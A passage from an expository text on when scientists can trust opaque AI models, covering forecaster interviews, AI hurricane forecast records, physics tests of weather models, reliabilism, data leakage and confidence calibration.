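| After the experiment | 1% | 6% | 93% |

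Passing the faithfulness test mainly makes it more likely that the model is using a shortcut, so a faithful explanation shouldn't be mistaken for a discovery. After the second test, the chance that the feature is real is still no better than even. If the experiment had failed, that chance would have fallen back to 15%, not to zero, because an experiment can miss a real effect.

The tests differ greatly in cost, so it makes sense to run them in this order. Between the first and the second, a laboratory can also cheaply check whether other equally accurate models rely on the feature. Before running the experiment, it should write down the result it predicts and record how many features it examined. A biologist who looks through 4,608 features and follows up the most interesting one should initially put the chance that it is real at much less than 15%.

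Some scientists can't run the last test. A climate scientist, for example, can't warm one ocean and leave the others alone, so they have to look for a natural event that changed only that feature, or change it in a physics-based simulation. A simulation is weaker evidence because it has its own assumptions about the climate. Until there is a better test, the scientist can publish the feature's effect as a hypothesis, along with the observation that would refute it.

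## Confidence from testing and track record

Weather forecasters can often judge a model without an explanation, because they can compare each prediction with the actual weather within days. This makes them a good group for studying what experts rely on when they do not know how a model works.

### What forecasters want to know about a new model

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 forecasters from the US National Weather Service (NWS) about two AI products that the service was not yet using. Nine examined a neural network that estimates whether a storm will be a supercell (a storm with a rotating updraught), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. The other seven examined a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that estimates the chance of hail at least 2.54 cm across.

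The forecasters read a short introduction and rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then read six sets of facts about the product, said how each set affected its trustworthiness, and rated it again.

| Information | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well past forecasts matched the weather (verification) | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| The AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
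| How the developers trained it (14 responses) | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Who developed it | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| An interactive display of its output (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Its input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with an official hail forecast (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Results when applied to a different weather model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

First ratings ranged from 2 to 8 and final ratings from 3.5 to 9. Three of the forecasters who saw the hail product declined to give a first rating because they knew too little about it. One forecaster, who told the researchers "I don't trust black boxes", raised their rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further. Another said using a new product once or twice would not be enough. A third did not need to know how a model worked if it performed well.

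The last row of the table describes a distribution shift. The developers trained the network on simulations from one physics-based weather model and then applied it to simulations from another. Two forecasters trusted it less for that reason, while some of the four who trusted it more were impressed that it still did well.

These interviews can't show whether the forecasters' trust was calibrated, because nobody saw a product that performed badly and nearly every fact raised trust. Researchers could test this by giving some forecasters the same product with poor verification scores.

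None of the facts was an attribution map. Before the interviews, the forecasters had rated 20 kinds of information as essential, useful or unnecessary, both for learning a new product and for using it at work. At least half rated 13 of them essential for learning, for work or for both. These included comparing the output with observations, knowing when the product fails and, while learning it, knowing why it works or fails. Fewer than half rated the item covering attribution heatmaps and rankings of inputs essential in either setting.

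Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML*, added 13 interviews about coastal fog to these 16 and found that the label "AI" did not put forecasters off. It made some more enthusiastic, while others cared little about how developers had built a product and more about how well its forecasts matched observations.

### Attribution maps in a rain forecast

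*Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype display for a Korean neural network that uses radar images to predict no rain, light rain or heavy rain up to six hours ahead. Four forecasters compared three versions of the display. One showed only the predictions, and the other two added the model's past performance in the current type of rainfall, its confidence at each location, and an attribution map.

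The forecasters reported more trust in the versions with explanations. The performance figures and confidence display each raised trust somewhat, but the forecasters found the attribution maps hard to understand. They also doubted they would use the maps or the confidence display at work, where they have to decide quickly. The study had only four participants and did not measure their decisions, so it is weak evidence that performance figures help more than maps.

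The researchers averaged the maps from 75 cases and found that each prediction depended mostly on radar data from within about 150 km. Rain moving at 60 km an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so the model may have little basis for predicting rain that arrives later. Consistent with this, its score for heavy rain fell from 0.604 at one hour to 0.326 at three hours and 0.126 at six, on a scale where 1 means no missed rain and no false alarms. Forecasts get harder with time anyway, so the limited range may explain only part of the fall. A forecaster could see from the scores alone that the later hours were less reliable, but the maps also showed a possible cause that developers could try to fix.

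Scientists who use AI for other kinds of work may have no such scores. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) describes interviews with 17 scientists about AI systems that carry out research tasks, such as reviewing papers or analysing data. Ai2, a research institute that develops AI for science, sorted their concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several interviewees checked AI answers against the original papers. Ai2 concludes that even a correct result may be unsuitable for scientific use if researchers cannot inspect how the system produced it.

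The forecasters and these scientists seem to want different things, but they also get different feedback. Forecasters can check a storm forecast against the weather that follows, but no later event shows whether a literature review left out an important paper, so the scientist has to examine how the agent did the review. These agents also do many kinds of tasks, and a good record on one may not apply to another.

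### The hurricane record

According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report from news agency AFP, the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the model blends that guide its forecasts. On average, the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

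Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compares DeepMind's model with the center's forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' positions more accurately than the center did, by up to 30% at five days. It was about level with the center on storm strength, where HCCA, an aid that blends several models and corrects their biases, did best.

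Hurricane Isaias, in October, was a difficult test for the models. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore near Destin. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) adds that two leading physics-based systems predicted a landfall time at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours. The center's blended forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's on the storm's strength.

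One storm is weak evidence, however many forecasts a model issues for it. Those forecasts concern the same weather, so a model that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. The number of separate storms matters more. Suppose a model has forecast $n$ independent storms without a serious failure. The highest failure rate $p$ that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

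$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

For 30 storms, $p$ is about 10%, and for 300 it is about 1%. A season or two can therefore show that a model is usually good, but can't rule out an occasional severe failure.

A track record also applies only to the quantity that was predicted. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm position about as well as DeepMind's, but Lowry reports that it predicted storm strength less accurately than a forecast based on past averages. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the strength errors to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction did not yet cover the model's ensembles, which professional forecasters use most.

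Hurricane experts rely on these models but aren't comfortable doing so. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that forecasters like to know why a model gets the right answer, and that he doesn't know why this one does. An individual model's predictions can also change sharply from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest position errors, but its predictions at first shifted far more than the center's forecast. The center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials order evacuations based on them.

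That policy may explain part of the gap between the center's position forecasts and the model's. Some of the rest may come from forecasters relying too little on the model, since the center's average errors would have been smaller if it had repeated the model's positions. But forecasters did not know in advance which model would have the best season. They also had information the model lacked. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

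### Testing a model's physics

Accurate positions and wind speeds don't show that a model has the rest of the storm right. A forecast can be nearly right about wind, temperature and humidity separately and still combine them in a way that the real atmosphere did not. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, tested six AI models and one physics-based model for this on 820 heatwaves, cold spells, periods of heavy rain and tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. They calculated quantities that depend on several variables together, such as how strongly the wind gathers moisture into a region. They then compared each forecast with a reconstruction of the real weather and turned the error $E$ into a score from 0 to 100:

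$$q=100\,e^{-(E/S)^2}$$

Here $S$ sets how harshly the score penalises an error of a given size.

For Tropical Cyclone Meari, two forecasts differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary error measures but by 9.51 points on the physics score. No model was best at everything. For tropical cyclones, Aurora best reproduced the winds around the centre, and GraphCast best reproduced the warm core. The 9.51-point difference is hard to interpret because it depends on the tolerances that Wang and colleagues chose, and Meari is a single selected case. The comparison matters more to a scientist studying how cyclones work than to a forecaster who only needs to know where one is going.

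Researchers can also test a model on weather that never happened. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on the weather from 1979 to 2017. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. Left alone, the model would have moved away from this average, so they subtracted that movement at every step:

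$$x(t+1)=N(x(t))-\bigl[N(\bar{x})-\bar{x}\bigr]+f$$

Here $N$ is the model, $x(t)$ is the state of the atmosphere, $\bar{x}$ is the average state, and $f$ is any steady influence the researchers add, such as heating. Without a disturbance, the state stays at $\bar{x}$, so any change must come from the disturbance.

Hakim and Masanam found that local disturbances in the model spread in a way largely consistent with theory and observations. They had expected the model to fail, because nothing in its training stops a local disturbance from affecting the whole planet at once, which is physically impossible.

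| Disturbance | Model's response |
|---|---|
| Tropical air warmed steadily by 0.1°C a day | Waves spread out of the tropics and grew over 20 days |
| Low-pressure trough over the western North Pacific in winter | Realistic storms and fronts developed; in summer they were much weaker |
| Low pressure at one height, with no matching wind | Wind rose to about 10 metres per second in three hours, and by six hours had turned to blow around the low |
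| Weak low over the subtropical Atlantic | A hurricane formed if the low was deeper than about 5 hectopascals, but not if the air was dry |

These four tests are better evidence about new conditions than another score on ordinary days, because the inputs were unlike the training data. However, the researchers chose the tests themselves, judged most of the results by their general resemblance to earlier studies, and did not run a physics-based model on the same disturbances. A model can also respond correctly without working the way nature does, as with the glowing cell. Hakim and Masanam suggest using such models to try out many ideas quickly, then testing the promising ones in a physics-based model.

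These results are compatible with what Lowry told Meszaros, that AI models do not use the atmosphere's governing equations to make predictions. Pangu-Weather was not given the equations, but in these four cases it had learned to respond roughly as they require.

### Is a reliable process enough?

Some philosophers argue that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody understands the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this view for computer simulations. No human could follow every step of a large simulation, so if justification required that, scientists could hardly ever believe a simulation's results. On their account, called computational reliabilism, scientists can be justified in believing the results if they have good evidence that the simulation is reliable. They list four sources of such evidence:

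- verification and validation, which check that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of earlier successes and failures
- expert knowledge

They expect much of the argument to extend to other uses of computers where suitable methods exist. DeepMind's hurricane model has a two-season track record, and experts examine its forecasts before the center issues its own. Its robustness is less certain because its predictions can change a lot between runs. Verification is harder to apply because programmers can check a simulation's calculations against written equations but have no such standard for a neural network's learned rule.

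Scientists know a model's reliability only for conditions like those they have tested, which is a serious objection to trusting it on its overall record. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, made up of 942 of the 980 ordinary cases but only eight of the 20 rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its chance of being right about the next rare case is closer to 40%. A scientist who doesn't know that the model is less accurate on such cases will use the 95% figure. Cases can also be grouped in many ways. A storm, for example, may be an October storm, a Gulf storm and a storm that strengthens quickly, and the model's record may differ for each group.

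The objection applies to physics-based models too. For Isaias, the two leading physics-based systems had position errors more than twice the five-year average, even though scientists know their equations. Still, the laws behind those equations should hold in a warmer climate that nobody has observed. Scientists need other evidence that an AI model will work in such a climate, such as tests like Hakim and Masanam's. Reliabilism is therefore a good defence of relying on a model in familiar conditions, but a much weaker one in unfamiliar conditions.

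Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a high score on held-out data gives some reason to believe a model's outputs, but usually less than a discipline requires before accepting a finding. Scientists can avoid this problem by using the model only to find ideas and then justifying them in another way.

Duede's first example comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between the geometric properties of a knot and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then found that its errors were most sensitive to three of the geometric properties, which mathematicians used to formulate a conjecture. The conjecture still needed a proof, which would not rely on the network's accuracy or its explanation.

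Confirming predictions independently suits a mathematician, or a chemist who can test a compound before anyone takes it. A hurricane forecaster cannot independently confirm a prediction before the storm arrives, but has to issue a warning anyway. For that decision, the model's record and expert judgement may be the best evidence available.

### When the test itself is faulty

Data leakage can make a model's record look better than it is. Leakage occurs when information that the model would not have in real use gets into its training or its test. Suppose a hospital has several scans of each patient and divides the scans at random, so that 60% of the test scans come from patients who are also in the training data. If the model recognises those patients and is right 98% of the time, but is right only 70% of the time on new patients, its test score is

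$$0.6\times 98\%+0.4\times 70\%=86.8\%$$

The hospital will publish an accuracy of 87% for a model that will be correct for 70% of its future patients. Keeping all of a patient's scans in either the training set or the test set would correct this error.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, gathered reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They describe three broad kinds: test data that are not properly separate from the training data, inputs that the model should not have, and test data that do not represent the cases the scientist cares about. They also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars, several of which had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantially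 better than logistic regression.

Leakage can be harder to detect from an explanation than a model's reliance on a letter in the corner of an X-ray. If a model recognises a patient from the training data by the shape of the ribs, the explanation map may highlight an ordinary part of the chest. If researchers fill in missing values using the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, every input looks normal. The fault is in how the researchers prepared the data, so a reader has to check their procedure or code.

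The best protection against testing a model on data it was trained on is to use events that have not yet happened. Nobody could have trained a 2025 model on Isaias's 2026 path. Biologists get similar protection from a competition, held every two years, in which teams predict protein shapes before the answers are public. Beisbart notes that the first AlphaFold won it in 2018 and that AlphaFold 2 did spectacularly well in 2020. Where researchers can't wait for new events, they can train on earlier years and test on later ones, as long as nobody adjusts the model after seeing the test results.

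### A model's confidence in its own prediction

Even an unbiased test score is an average over many predictions, but a scientist often needs to know how far to trust a single one. Many models supply a confidence score with each output. These confidence scores are calibrated if predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level.

Neural networks are often overconfident. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

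$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a model is always 90% confident but right only 60% of the time, its error is 0.30.

A simple correction, called temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the raw scores for heavy rain, light rain and no rain are 3, 1 and 0. The usual conversion gives heavy rain a probability of 84%. Dividing the scores by $T=2$ first lowers that to 63%. Heavy rain remains the most probable outcome, so the prediction doesn't change. Kim and colleagues used a version that learns a separate $T$ for each location in an image.

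| Hours ahead | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.232 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.290 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0.320 | 0.003 |

The six-hour forecasts ended with the smallest calibration error, although they were the worst at predicting heavy rain. Calibration matches a model's confidence to how often it is right, but doesn't make its predictions more accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every prediction 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence score can't help anyone tell the right predictions from the wrong ones.

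AlphaFold 2's score does vary usefully. For each amino acid in a protein, it estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the predicted local structure will match an experiment. Jumper and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, compared the average score for each of 10,795 protein chains with the accuracy the prediction turned out to have. The line that best fitted the results was

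$$\text{accuracy}=0.997\times\text{score}-1.17$$

so chains with a score of 80 had an accuracy of about 79 on average. The correlation was 0.76, which leaves room for individual chains to do much better or worse than their score.

AlphaFold's confidence score varies along the protein, so a biologist can rely on the high-scoring core of a structure and ignore an uncertain loop at its edge. The score is local, though, so two parts of a protein can each score highly while their position relative to each other is wrong. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared predictions with experimental data and found that many matched closely, but some parts with very high confidence did not.

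In the study of chest X-rays at several hospitals, the network's confidence score was a better guide than its saliency maps to whether a single finding was correct. But a score calibrated on one hospital's patients may be too high for another's. A laboratory can check this with its own cases. If only 82 of 100 predictions made with about 90% confidence are right, the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, and the laboratory should recalibrate the score before relying on it.
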